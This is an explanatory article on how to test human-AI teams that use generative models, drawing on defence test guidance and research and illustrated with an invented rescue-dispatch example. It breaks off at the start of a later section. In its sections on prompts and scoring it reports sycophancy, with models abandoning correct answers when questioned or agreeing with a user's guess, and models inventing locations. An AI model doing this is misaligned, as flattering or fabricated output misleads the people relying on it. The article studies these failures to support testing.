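# Evaluating human-AI teams that include generative AI

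## How are human-machine teams normally tested?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Defence documents mostly use the older phrase "human-machine team". Examples include a radiologist reading scans with a diagnostic model and a soldier clearing a building with an unmanned vehicle. Evaluating such a team means assessing how well the people and machines do the job together, rather than how good the machine is alone. Most of the methods come from military procurement and from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and they predate machines that could write their own plans.

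The following example and its figures are invented. A county rescue service has two emergency dispatchers on shift and a language model that drafts search plans. One dispatcher talks to callers and field crews, and the other keeps the map and sends crews out. The model reads the call notes, weather and terrain data, and proposes which areas to search, in what order, and who should search them. The dispatchers accept, change or reject the draft, and the model writes a new one when news comes in.

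The model is this team's generative component, meaning a part of the system that produces new text, images, plans or actions instead of choosing from a fixed set. Such a component is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. An older planning aid might have offered six stock search patterns, while this model can produce a plan that nobody at the service has seen.

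Suppose that after some weeks the first dispatcher notices that the model works best with short notes, and starts trimming hers. The second finds the plans clear and stops reading the notes. When a caller mentions that the missing hiker has a bad knee, the information never reaches the person who sends out the crews. This is emergent behaviour, a pattern that nobody designed and that appears only when the team's members interact, so testing the model or either dispatcher alone would miss it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the term more loosely, also applying it to abilities of a model that surprised its own developers, such as ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs, and to side effects of joining software components.

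Trust is a person's attitude towards depending on a system when something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does: accepting, changing, checking or rejecting the system's output, or handing it a task. Reliance can easily change while trust stays the same. For example, a dispatcher who thinks poorly of a model might redraw its plan when she has one call open, but send the plan out unchanged when she has five. Trust calibration is how closely trust or reliance matches what the system can do, overall and case by case.

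A tester at the rescue service could examine the model, the person using it, or the team. To test the model, the tester could give it the records of 200 old searches and compare its plans with the places where crews found the missing people. To test the person, they could show a dispatcher drafts, some with planted errors, and measure how many errors she catches and how hard she has to work. To test the team, they could run whole incidents with both dispatchers, the model and ringing phones, and time how long a crew takes to reach the hiker.

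Suppose the score is the percentage of simulated searches that succeed within two hours. The dispatchers score 70 without the model, the model's unedited plans score 75, and the dispatchers and model together score 73. Synergy is the team's score minus the score of its better member working alone, so here it is 73 − 75 = −2. Human gain is the team's score minus the person's score without the AI. Here the pair of dispatchers counts as the person, so human gain is 73 − 70 = +3. The model helps the dispatchers, but their edits make its plans slightly worse on average. Nobody could have calculated the team's score from the two separate scores.

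*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report that advised the US Air Force, gives one fundamental measure of success: the human-AI system does better than the human alone, the AI alone, or the system's previous version. The report doesn't specify whether a team has to beat all three or just one, and whether the dispatch team passes depends on which is meant. It also acknowledges that early versions of a model often do worse than the system they replace.

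People also disagree about when a machine counts as a teammate. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) require a machine teammate to pursue the same goal as the people, affect the current state of things, and coordinate its actions with theirs. A tool takes inputs rather than goals and needs direct instruction. By that standard, a model that drafts only when a dispatcher presses a button is close to a tool, while one that redrafts on its own when a caller rings back, and proposes moving a crew, is a teammate or nearly so. The definition of a human-AI team given above covers both.

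Loose use of the term "human-AI teaming" makes it harder to apply one study's results to another team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, read 252 papers on the subject and excluded 111 because they used the phrase only to refer to the performance of a system that included people, without describing the set-up further. The teams in the 53 experimental papers they analysed fell into five types. In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer between such arrangements, and they offer a checklist for reporting them. This gives testers a reason to record, before anything else, who depends on whom, who leads, who can talk to whom and how long the team stays together.

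### A standard protocol, step by step

A test protocol is a written plan for who takes part in a test, which scenarios they run, what the testers vary and what they measure. Large US military programmes put the overall plan into a "test and evaluation master plan", which has its own Department of Defense rulebook, *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024).

Testing starts with defining the team's requirements and intended use. The rescue service, for example, might require a workable plan within four minutes of a call, by day or night, with up to five incidents open, and require that a dispatcher always make the final decision. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for a detailed understanding of what the system, including its people, should do, how it should do it, and what might prevent it from doing so. A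 badly chosen target at this stage can undermine all the work that follows. The department's guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards catching every attack, training will penalize misses so heavily that the detector may produce too many false alarms to be useful on a real mission.

Requirements written without observing the work tend to be incomplete, so the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends that testers first watch and interview people doing their jobs. It cites a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Beede and colleagues (2020) discovered the reasons only through fieldwork.

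Next, the testers script perhaps a dozen incidents, each with lines for the caller, a weather feed, a map and a hidden true position for the missing person, so that they know what a good plan would have been. A script also lets them replay the same incident for another crew. In its manual, the Department of Defense requires a separate data set for testing the model, which the developers never see. The data must be representative of real operations and allow for spurious or wrong inputs. For dispatch, these would include a caller who gives the wrong trail name.

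The scenarios differ in ways that the testers choose, and the usual method for choosing is design of experiments. Each thing that they vary is a factor and each setting of it is a level. The rescue service might take visibility (day or night), load (one open call or five) and the caller's information (good or poor), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. From the results the testers can fit an equation. With only two of the factors it looks like this:

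time to plan = b₀ + b₁ × visibility + b₂ × load + b₁₂ × visibility × load + error

Here b₁ and b₂ are the sizes of the separate effects, and b₁₂ measures whether a heavy load hurts more at night than by day.

Without this step, an average can hide the conditions in which a machine fails. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley asks what it means when an operator hears that her machine teammate is 90 per cent accurate. The machine may fail every time in poor visibility. If a tenth of the tests took place in fog, and the machine failed all of those and no others, it would still be 90 per cent accurate overall.

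The fitted equation can also estimate performance at untested points, such as three open calls at dusk. This works if performance changes smoothly between the tested points. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that the performance of machine-learning models often does not change smoothly, so the method tends to make them look more predictable than they are and to miss the worst cases. The department advises testers to add adversarial searches, in which they choose each test based on the result of the last one to find where the system breaks.

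Testers also need operators. To judge the quality of training, the same guidebook calls for representative service members rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, who are hand-picked and could make any product look good. At the rescue service, that means ordinary dispatchers with the training every dispatcher will get. Such people are expensive and scarce, and some researchers now substitute a simulated user, a language model prompted or trained to play the human side of an interaction. A human digital twin is a simulated user with added traits, such as personality, role and memory, that let it stand in for a particular kind of team member.

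Testers run each combination of factors several times with different crews. Each crew gets the combinations in a different order, so that testers don't mistake the effect of practice for an effect of daylight. The spread between runs of the same combination shows how large the error term is. Suppose crews' times on the same incident have a standard deviation of three minutes. The mean of nine crews then has a standard error of 3/√9 = 1 minute, and a one-minute improvement after a software change could easily be due to chance. With 36 crews, the standard error falls to half a minute. Few programmes can pay for 36 crews, which is a large part of why tests of teams tend to be small.

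Testers first record task performance, traditionally the quality of the result and the time taken. The operational-test manual adds how often the system carried out unintended tasks. Workload usually comes from ratings that operators give afterwards, though the Department of Defense wants it measured under abnormal as well as normal conditions, as far as safety allows. Self-ratings of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, are weak evidence because someone who has lost track may not know it. A stronger method is to pause the simulation, ask the dispatcher where each crew is and which areas nobody has searched, and check the answers against the record. This takes effort, and the guidebook advises against promising it without the resources to do it.

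Usability covers whether the tool is useful for the task and easy to operate. Testers usually measure trust with a rating-scale questionnaire, and they can measure reliance with a log of which drafts the dispatchers accepted, edited or discarded. They may also test a person's mental model of the AI, or her picture of how it works, by asking her to predict what it will do next. The 2022 National Academies committee considered measures of workload and situation awareness well studied. It was less satisfied with measures of trust and mental models, because researchers kept producing new scales and no one had established which were reliable or valid.

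### Developmental and operational testing

Military programmes do this testing in two stages. In developmental testing, which runs alongside design, engineers test components, then subsystems, then the assembled product, and check the results against the contract. In operational testing, users try to carry out the mission with the product under realistic conditions. According to the 2023 National Academies report, developmental testing of aircraft focuses on flight safety, and operational testing focuses on tactics and ways of operating.

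At the rescue service, developmental testing would include replaying the 200 old searches, checking that every coordinate in a plan exists on the map, and having a dispatcher click through the screens. The operational test would be a full evening in the real control room, with actors on the phones, noise on the radio and crews who answer late. Good results in developmental testing don't guarantee good results in the operational test. CNAS (2025), a Washington security policy think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module or a whole system may not correlate directly with performance in operations, and favours revising the measures as testing proceeds.

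The two-stage sequence depends on development finishing. In 2022, the National Academies committee judged that the sequence was reasonable for deterministic systems, which give the same output for the same input, but would not be sustainable for systems that include AI, largely because their software keeps changing. The committee wanted tests with users before each update, especially when the update changes what the system displays or how it behaves. It wanted those tests to cover how easily users can anticipate and notice unexpected behaviour, and how quickly the maintainers can fix it.

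The Department of Defense has since moved some way in this direction. Its 2025 guidebook describes testing as a continuum in which operational users take part early and some evaluation continues after the system enters service. Many programmes may not work like this in practice, because every extra round of testing requires money, staff and range time, and the guidebook lists scarce resources among the main obstacles.

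Civilian buyers often lack even the two stages. Beede and colleagues observed in 2020 that it was neither required nor customary for developers to evaluate AI systems in real-world settings. A county rescue service would probably have to write its own test protocol or rely on the supplier's claims.

### What the official guidance asks for

The defence documents agree that a team's score is not the sum of its members' scores. Wojton and colleagues sorted team measures into three groups. Capability is what the team brings to the test, such as shared knowledge of the mission and clear roles. Interaction is how the members work together, including their joint awareness of the situation, their cohesion and how they divide their attention. Performance is the result, such as the quality and timeliness of joint decisions. Testers who assess the human's attention and judgement should also assess the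 machine's equivalents, its information processing and decision algorithms.

Their example is a rescue at a collapsed building. A drone looks for survivors from overhead, a robot on the ground pulls them out, and a human medic treats them. A count of survivors would not show whether the drone searched in sensible places or whether the robot understood the drone's alerts. The count can even mislead, because a mission may succeed although one member performed badly, and the weakness then goes unnoticed until a harder mission exposes it.

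According to the briefing, a framework of this kind shows whether a team is effective in general, not only during the observed task. This strong claim holds only if coordination that works on one task carries over to others. Four years later, the Department of Defense sorted team interaction under almost the same three headings (team perspective, cooperative behaviour and resources). It still described the link between the members' resources and the team's effectiveness as relatively unstudied, and said that anyone who wants to generalise from particular scenarios needs to understand that link. The list of things to measure has therefore changed little since 2021, and there is little evidence for generalising from those measurements.

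Organisations have been slow to make testing of human-machine teams routine. A National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for developing and assessing measures of how people and systems work together. It recommended that the department's leaders prioritise such measures from design through to service. It also preferred asking how users gain "justified confidence" in a system over time to treating trust as a yes-or-no matter.

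The 2025 guidebook's executive summary lists emergent behaviour and calibrated trust among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. The guidebook's more detailed advice follows a framework by the department's central AI office, which lists 13 aspects of how people use such systems and gives an action for each. Some actions have much more method behind them than others, as this selection shows.

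| What to assess | What testers should do | Method on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions | Established measures |
| Situation awareness | Go beyond self-report | Established measures |
| Trust and reliance | Measure trust across operating conditions and compare it with how the system performs | Surveys, behavioural tests and interviews; the entry sets no scale or threshold |
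| The AI's explanations | Measure their effect on decisions and on the mission | No off-the-shelf measure |
| Emergent behaviour | Pay for free-play tests and follow up whatever appears | No off-the-shelf measure |

The guidebook defines trust as a belief that one can depend on the system, and reliance as using it in uncertain situations. It considers trust properly calibrated when reliance matches the system's performance. A questionnaire alone therefore cannot establish calibration, which requires records of what people did and how often the system was right. The guidebook also names two failures to look for, automation bias (relying too much on the machine) and algorithm aversion (avoiding it when it would have helped). It leaves each test team to decide how large a mismatch a programme may tolerate.

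The guidebook gives good but limited advice on testing for emergent behaviour, which is to use free play, an exercise without a script in which every team member, human or machine, can act as it sees fit. The dispatchers might work a simulated four-hour shift while testers watch for habits that nobody planned. Free play fits poorly with the rest of the protocol because a session never repeats exactly, so testers cannot average it with others or fit an equation to it. With no accepted measure, they depend on an observer recognising an odd pattern when it occurs, and a team that trims its notes may simply look efficient. The guidebook also warns that emergent behaviour may increase once systems are in service, and asks programmes to plan and budget for monitoring it. The operational-test manual also requires testers to characterise emergent behaviour, but only for systems that learn and change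 with their input data, which leaves out habits that develop between people and an unchanging model.

The larger gap is in guidance for testing the generative components themselves. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explains in a webinar that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how. The department's December 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI, and the department says it will update the text when test procedures for such systems mature. The guidebook, published two months later, leaves the emerging issues of testing generative AI to future releases and describes the discipline as still in its infancy. Neither document yet covers testing a military version of the dispatchers' model.

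In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) published a separate guidebook for autonomous systems. It helps with generative systems that act without waiting for approval, but the department distinguishes autonomy (handing a machine a task) from AI (one means of doing it). An AI planner whose drafts wait for a dispatcher's decision has little autonomy in this sense, so its testers have to adapt advice written mainly for classifiers and other predictive models.

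### Disturbing a team on purpose

Researchers on team coordination have long used a technique that measures interaction more directly than most of the measures above: they deliberately disturb a working team and measure how it recovers. According to the National Academies committee, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2019) developed a method that tracks the human and machine parts of a system before, during and after a disturbance in a simulated setting. It aims to show which parts depend on which, and what unintended consequences a surprise can have.

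At the rescue service, the testers might cut the radio link to one search crew for five minutes without warning. Throughout the run, they log the lag between news arriving and the plan being updated. Before the cut, the lag is about 90 seconds. During the cut it climbs to six minutes, because the model keeps drafting plans around a crew that no longer answers and the second dispatcher takes a while to notice. The recovery time is the eight minutes it takes, after the link returns, for the lag to settle back at 90 seconds. Another pair of dispatchers may find the hiker just as quickly but take twenty minutes to recover, and the two teams would score the same on a test that recorded only the outcome.

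Questionnaires interrupt people and reach them too late, so this line of research relies on communication, which almost every team produces anyway. The measures mostly use the flow of messages (who contacts whom, how often, who starts) rather than their content. Flow alone can reveal emergent behaviour. McNeese and colleagues (2018) followed teamwork with an AI teammate that predated large language models and found that it communicated less proactively than human teammates did. Over time, the people on its team also became less proactive, and the team's coordination suffered. But a model that writes fluent prose can send the right number of messages at the right moments and get the hiker's location wrong in all of them, and measures of flow would miss the error.

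A related and simpler measure, common in automation research, is out-of-the-loop recovery time, or how long a person needs to take over after the machine has been in control. The rescue service could switch the model off in the middle of an incident and measure how long the dispatchers take to make a workable plan of their own.

Perturbation tests give testers a repeatable procedure that produces a number for the team rather than for any one member, which the guidebook's advice on emergence does not. They do not replace the standard protocol, however. They show only how a team copes with disturbances the tester thought of, and a simulated radio failure lacks some of the confusion of a real one. The National Academies committee called this and similar work on resilience promising, but said it needed more research before testers would have validated methods.

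### What the protocol takes for granted

The usual protocol, with scripts, factors and averages, depends on four assumptions. All of them are reasonable for a radar or a cockpit display.

- The system is stable. Testers pool the crews who ran on Monday with those who ran on Friday, and the buyer expects the product in service to be the one they tested. A supplier that updates the language model on Wednesday breaks both links.
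- Testers can list the outputs that matter in advance. The scoring key for each scenario depends on it, as does the training that teaches dispatchers which errors to look for. A model that composes its plans can produce one for which the key has no entry.
- Runs are comparable. If two crews work through the same script, any difference between them should come from the crews, from the chosen factors or from ordinary chance. A model that words or orders its plan differently each time gives the two crews different incidents to deal with.
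- A short test represents later use. Two days in a simulator have to stand for months on shift, during which people get used to the system and change how they work around it. The dispatchers' trimmed notes took weeks to become a habit, so a two-day trial would have ended before there was anything to see.

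## Why can these tests miss behaviour when the machine generates its output?

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects the probabilities for the next token, so a small early difference can grow. If the dispatcher types the same notes twice, one draft of a search plan may begin "Start at the creek" and the other "Start at the car park", and the two may have little in common by the end.

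### The same call, a different plan

Once a model drafts the plans, two runs of the same script are no longer comparable. If one draft mentions the hiker's bad knee and another leaves it out, the crew with the first draft may find him sooner even if both crews work equally well.

Some of this variation is ordinary noise, which testers can offset by testing more crews. Suppose an older planning aid always gave the same plan for the same call, and crews' times had a standard deviation of three minutes. Testing nine crews would then give a standard error of one minute. If the model's varying drafts add an independent standard deviation of two minutes, the variance rises from 9 to 9 + 4 = 13, and the testers need 13 crews for the same precision.

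Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) explains that values near zero make the output more predictable. However, *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that repeated queries can produce inconsistent answers even at a temperature of zero. Testers who lower the temperature only for the trial are also testing a different version of the product from the one people will use. Another option is to show every crew the same prewritten draft. This gives every crew the same treatment, but the draft can't respond to what the dispatcher types, and that response is what the testers want to observe.

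Variation in the output is a problem when some answers to the same prompt are acceptable and others are not. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, a survey for military testers, that stakeholders often ask for "near deterministic behavior". She suggests repeating a prompt many times, counting the distinct answers and scoring each as successful or unsuccessful. The scoring is needed because different answers can all be good, as ten different summaries of a complicated report may be.

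Testers who run the same input several times need a rule for combining the results. In software engineering, an oracle is the rule that decides whether an output passes. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges one run, from an aggregated oracle, which judges a batch. The right way to aggregate depends on the requirement. "Every coordinate must lie on the map" should fail if one run in fifty breaks it, while "the plan should be easy to read" could pass if most runs meet it. Dobslaw and colleagues examined three popular open-source testing tools in early 2025 and found that all three counted each run of the same input as a separate result and could not combine them.

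### How many sessions would it take?

Suppose that in 1 of every 200 sessions the team does something that nobody planned for, such as sending a crew to a trail that the model made up. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing this at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 0.5% of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 sessions, a respectable number for a team test, is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. The testers will probably not see it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need 598 sessions, the smallest n for which 0.995ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

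The true failure rate could also be as high as about 9.5% and still produce no cases in 30 sessions 5% of the time, since (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 at that rate. A rescue service with 2,000 incidents a year could then face about 190 such failures, compared with about ten at the supposed rate of 1 in 200.

Both calculations assume that an observer recognises the behaviour when it happens. If observers notice it only half the time, the chance of catching it in 30 sessions falls from 14% to about 7%.

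Testers often stretch a small number of crews by giving each one many tasks. Thirty teams that do ten tasks each produce 300 results, but results from the same team resemble one another, because the same people with the same habits produced them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 when two results from one team are no more alike than two from different teams, and 1 when a team's results are all the same. With m tasks per team, testers divide the number of results by the design effect:

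1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 300 results are equivalent to about 107 independent ones. Doubling the tasks to 20 per team raises this only to 125, while doubling the number of teams instead raises it to 214. Results from 30 teams can never be equivalent to more than 30/0.2 = 150 independent ones, however many tasks each team does.

Those figures are for estimating averages, and a rare habit can be harder to catch. If 1 team in 200 falls into the habit and then shows it on every task, giving each team ten tasks instead of one does not raise the chance of seeing it, which stays at 14% with 30 teams. Hardly anyone can run 598 sessions with real dispatchers, which is much of the appeal of simulated users.

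### The user writes part of the test

Testers of older machines knew every button an operator could press, but the input to a language model is whatever the operator writes. Dobslaw and colleagues cite research in which subtle changes to a prompt reversed the model's answer. In a longer exchange, the test script controls little after the start of the run, because each message also depends on the reply before it. Two crews who begin with the same call may be working on different problems by the twentieth minute.

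Testers could add wording to the factors in their design. O'Brien lists candidates including typing errors, jargon, unstated context, mistaken facts and several instructions in one prompt. The rescue service's original design had eight combinations. Adding those five as yes-or-no factors would raise the total to 256 (8 × 32), and testing each combination with nine crews would take 2,304 runs. Statisticians can choose a fraction of the combinations to test, but they would then be unable to detect some interactions between factors. O'Brien accepts that full coverage is infeasible even for a simple system and tells evaluators to prioritise.

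Each dispatcher also chooses her own wording, so the tester doesn't control it. If experienced dispatchers write shorter notes and get worse plans, experience will correlate with bad plans in the log, and a careless analyst may blame the dispatchers' judgement. Scripted prompts would prevent this mistake, but the test would then miss how people write under pressure.

Some combinations of human and machine habits are worse than either habit alone. O'Brien warns of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that arises when developers train models on people's ratings. A dispatcher who writes "he must be on the north trail" may get a good-looking plan for the north trail. O'Brien also recommends a check, devised by Laban and colleagues in 2023, in which the tester replies "Are you sure?" and sees whether the model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. A tester who assessed the dispatcher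 alone would give her credit for asking "Are you sure?", even though the question can lead the model to abandon a correct answer. The underlying studies date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may yield to the user less often, but the check takes almost no effort.

### No answer key

When a model writes the plan, testers can't list in advance every output that matters. There may be several good plans, and a plan can be bad in ways that nobody thought to put in the answer key.

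A common shortcut is to count the words or phrases that the generated text shares with a reference answer. This works tolerably when there are few good ways to say something. But "search the creek before the ridge" and "search the ridge before the creek" contain the same words, so the reversed plan gets full marks when only single words are counted. The method also gives a low score to a good plan that uses different words from the reference.

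Human judges can do better, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the assessment of writing tasks inherently subjective. O'Brien counts a response as successful if it is a correct answer, an answer that a jury of experts finds satisfactory, or an appropriate refusal, such as "I don't know" when the documents don't contain the answer. Testers can easily overlook refusals, and a scoring key that rewards only complete plans will favour a model that invents a location over one that asks the caller for more details. Using another language model as the judge saves money, but Dobslaw and colleagues describe model-based scoring as unstable, so the scores can vary as well as the output being tested.

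Evaluators of a team can partly avoid this problem by scoring the result of the mission, such as whether the crew reaches the hiker within two hours, regardless of what the plan looked like. However, outcomes are slow to collect, and luck affects them. A bad plan can succeed because the hiker walked back to the road.

### The system changes after the test

The protocol assumes a stable system, but the system can change even when the buyer changes nothing. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which model providers' updates altered how an application behaved while its own code stayed the same. This undermines regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests to check that nothing has broken. A different result may come from the update or from ordinary variation between runs, and engineers can tell which only by running the tests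 repeatedly before and after the update.

Dobslaw and colleagues take the strict view that changing the model, its temperature or its prompt creates a new system under test. By this standard, the rescue service may have bought a product that nobody has tested. Few buyers could retest after every small change, but the rule implies that they should record the exact model, settings and prompt behind each result.

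How much a buyer can test depends heavily on how it acquires the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe three hypothetical purchases. In the first, a department commissions its own model and can test it throughout development. In the second, a department adapts another organisation's model with its own data (fine-tuning) and pays for retraining every six months. In the third, an agency buys small drones for searching disaster sites. A language model inside each drone turns operators' text messages into flight commands, and the agency knows nothing about that model or its training data. It can test the drones once, before it commits to a large order. A county rescue service would usually be in the third position, and an online supplier can also change the model later.

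Memory can also cause drift. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that stored memories and personalisation can change what a system retrieves and prioritises, so the "same" agent may follow a different policy from one session to the next. A short test therefore can't be assumed to represent later use. In a two-day trial, the model has almost no history with the dispatchers, but after six months it may have learned to leave out details that they never seemed to read. The obvious remedy is to retest after each change, though this has drawbacks too.

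### Whose mistake was it?

Another assumption behind two-stage testing, developmental and then operational, is that engineers who have checked the parts can trace a failure of the whole system. Suppose a search crew goes to the wrong ridge. The model may have named the wrong ridge, the screen may have cut off the end of the name, or the dispatcher may have misread it while handling five open calls. Each of these faults needs a different repair, and each part may have passed its own test.

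It can be hard to tell which part of a model caused a failure. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), a chapter of the report for the Air Force, warned that when an organisation adapts a large pre-trained model, it may be unclear whether a failure comes from the original model, the adaptation or the interaction between them. In *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, a report for the Department of Defense, Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty within the process of answering a question. A wrong answer may come from a failure to understand the question, to reason about it or to put the answer into words, and the answer alone often doesn't show which.

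A buyer who only wants to know whether the team works can ignore the cause if the test sampled enough sessions. But anyone who has to fix the team, or predict how it will perform with a new screen or a new model, needs to understand the cause.

### Four laboratory studies with generative tools

*Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Dillmann and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at BMW and several German universities, gives the most detailed account of these problems in tests with people. The researchers reviewed their notes, logs and study plans from four studies they had run between January 2024 and September 2025, to find what had gone wrong with the methods rather than to judge how well the products worked.

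In the first study, 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a stationary car and talked to an assistant built on a language model. They set a destination with a stop on the way, controlled the windows and lights by voice, asked about the car's functions and chatted about a topic of their choice. For half the time, they also did a tracking task on a screen in front of the car to imitate the mental load of driving. In the second study, 21 people used an assistant that could see the car's central display. They looked for charging stations, asked about a lake on the map and then explored freely.

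The other two studies concerned image generators for designers. The researchers first built a working tool that accepted typed prompts, scribbles and handwritten notes, but delays and recognition errors interfered. They switched to paper, and seven professional designers compared the three kinds of input across six tasks with no model responding. The fourth study returned to a working tool, with an unreported number of professional designers and design students.

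From these cases the researchers drew five challenges, each with a guideline in answer.

| Challenge | What happened in the studies | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| People fall back on familiar ways of using a system | Some designers kept typing prompts although they could sketch | Prepare participants for varying output: explain what they can do, ask about past experience, let them practise |
| Realism costs control | Working prototypes brought delays and unexpected replies | Match the prototype to the aim of the study, prepare fallbacks and record what the system did |
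| Feedback no longer shows whether the system understood | Some car users repeated commands, unsure whether the assistant had heard | Show how the system read the input, and ask afterwards what people had expected |
| Usability scores mix the interface with the model | Interviews traced low ratings to invented answers and delays | Add questions about trust and intent, and pair ratings with interviews |
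| Causes are hard to separate afterwards | An irrelevant image could come from the sketching tool or from the model | Run pilots, watch sessions live, adapt to failures and label them in the logs |

The fourth challenge affects many existing tests because testers routinely use the System Usability Scale, a short standard questionnaire based on the assumption that a product behaves much the same for everyone. In the second car study, the researchers separated sessions in which the assistant had made things up from those in which it hadn't, which helped them interpret the scores. This check is sensible but imperfect, because vague questions may provoke more invented answers, and the two groups of sessions would then also differ in the kinds of user they contain.

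Some of the guidelines conflict with the aims of a team test. In the image study, participants could retry a failed generation up to three times and then skip the task. This kept sessions moving, but if the analyst drops skipped tasks, the average leaves out the worst results. The researchers also alternated between two image models to reduce waiting times, so a participant's experience depended partly on which model was running. Logging the model behind each image let them detect this problem but did not remove it. Preparing participants carefully can also produce misleading results if ordinary dispatchers will never get the same warm-up.

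The evidence behind the guidelines is thin, and Park and colleagues are open about most of the reasons. They looked back at their own studies, which used short laboratory sessions and covered only two fields, and they describe the challenges as illustrative and not statistically generalisable. They didn't test whether following the guidelines gives better results. One recommendation, to introduce a system by its functions instead of as "AI", draws on a contrast between the car studies and the image studies, but those also differed in product, task and participants. Participants also tried out the tools alone, with little at stake. The challenges probably carry over to a control room, where a second dispatcher adds another possible cause for a tester to consider, but it is less clear whether the remedies do.

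### What engineers find hard

A test harness is software that feeds inputs to a program under controlled conditions and checks the outputs. Freeman and colleagues designed a general framework for one and applied it to two kinds of model. For a model that classifies radio signals, they judged the job fairly straightforward, with open-source tools widely available. For language models, they wanted more research on metrics, data sets and how to balance results from tasks whose objectives may compete.

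They surveyed the benchmarks available in 2024, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring method, and found many that measured whether an answer was accurate but few that measured the steps leading to it. For text completion, they found no reported benchmark for reasoning, generation or factual accuracy. Some of those gaps may have closed since.

They also recommend private test data, because public data will probably be used to train later models. A buyer of a commercial language model can hardly check whether it was trained on the test data. If local newspapers reported the rescue service's 200 old searches, the model's training data may include where the crews found people, and its score would then partly measure memory.

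Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish between a language model and the system built around it. The distinction matters because dispatchers interact only with the system. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines the software surrounding the model in ten large agent systems, programs in which a language model plans and takes actions. In one of them, OpenClaw, this software runs to more than 196,000 lines. The parts that process the model's output have to handle almost any text, and the study concludes that current testing largely fails to expose the risks from this interaction. So even the machine half of a human-AI team can contain emergent failures that tests of its parts miss.

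Less experienced developers tend to test by trying things out. Magalhaes and colleagues analysed 99 reports by students who had built 21 applications around language models for a university course. The most common method was manual exploration with a set of goals, followed by unplanned trials with little documentation. Fewer teams wrote scripted tests, and fewer still automated the checks that the model, database and screens worked together. The students reported unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to prompts and uncertainty about what counted as correct. They were third-year undergraduates, so the study is weak evidence of how a defence contractor would test, but a small supplier to county rescue services might work in a similar way.

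The review *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to a disconnect between software engineers and AI researchers, and treats testing such applications as a systems-level engineering task. A test of a human-AI team would have to include the people as part of that system.

### Don't people vary too?

Testers have always had to account for variation in human behaviour. A dispatcher handles the same call differently on Monday and Friday, so experimenters recruit more dispatchers and average the results. Speech recognisers and recommendation systems also make unpredictable errors or adapt to their users. If a language model is just one more source of variance, testers can account for it by doing more runs.

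Park and colleagues concede much of this. They don't claim that their challenges are unique to generative AI, and they cite earlier work on speech recognition and recommendation. They describe three of the five as amplified versions of old problems and one as redefined. They call only the gap in usability scoring new, but even that seems to predate generative AI. A driver who rated an older voice control after it misheard her three times was rating the recogniser as well as the interface. Their stronger point is that generative output varies more and that users get less help in working out why.

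Generative AI still differs from both earlier software and human teammates. Lou and colleagues argue, without reporting an experiment, that earlier planning programs worked within sets of actions that a tester could in principle list, and that earlier machine-learning systems kept the same rules until someone deliberately changed them. Human teammates are open-ended too, but shared norms and accountability limit how far they stray. A new dispatcher may plan a search oddly, but she is unlikely to invent a trail, and if she did she would have to explain herself to her supervisor. She would probably also sound unsure. Generated text can read just as smoothly when it has no basis, so a colleague loses one of the usual cues to check it.

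Averaging across crews also leaves the model's quirks in place. Thirty crews of two include 60 dispatchers, whose individual quirks partly cancel out, but all 30 crews work with the same version of one model. If that version tends to neglect creek beds, every crew gets plans that neglect them, and adding more crews won't help because the testers will still have sampled only one model. According to the National Academies, flaws in a base model are also likely to spread to the products adapted from it, so a second supplier's planner may neglect creek beds too.

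## What have studies of real teams found that tests of the AI alone did not predict?

A British experiment from 2024 is the clearest example of models that did well alone but badly with people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps members of the public work out what might be wrong with them and where to seek help.

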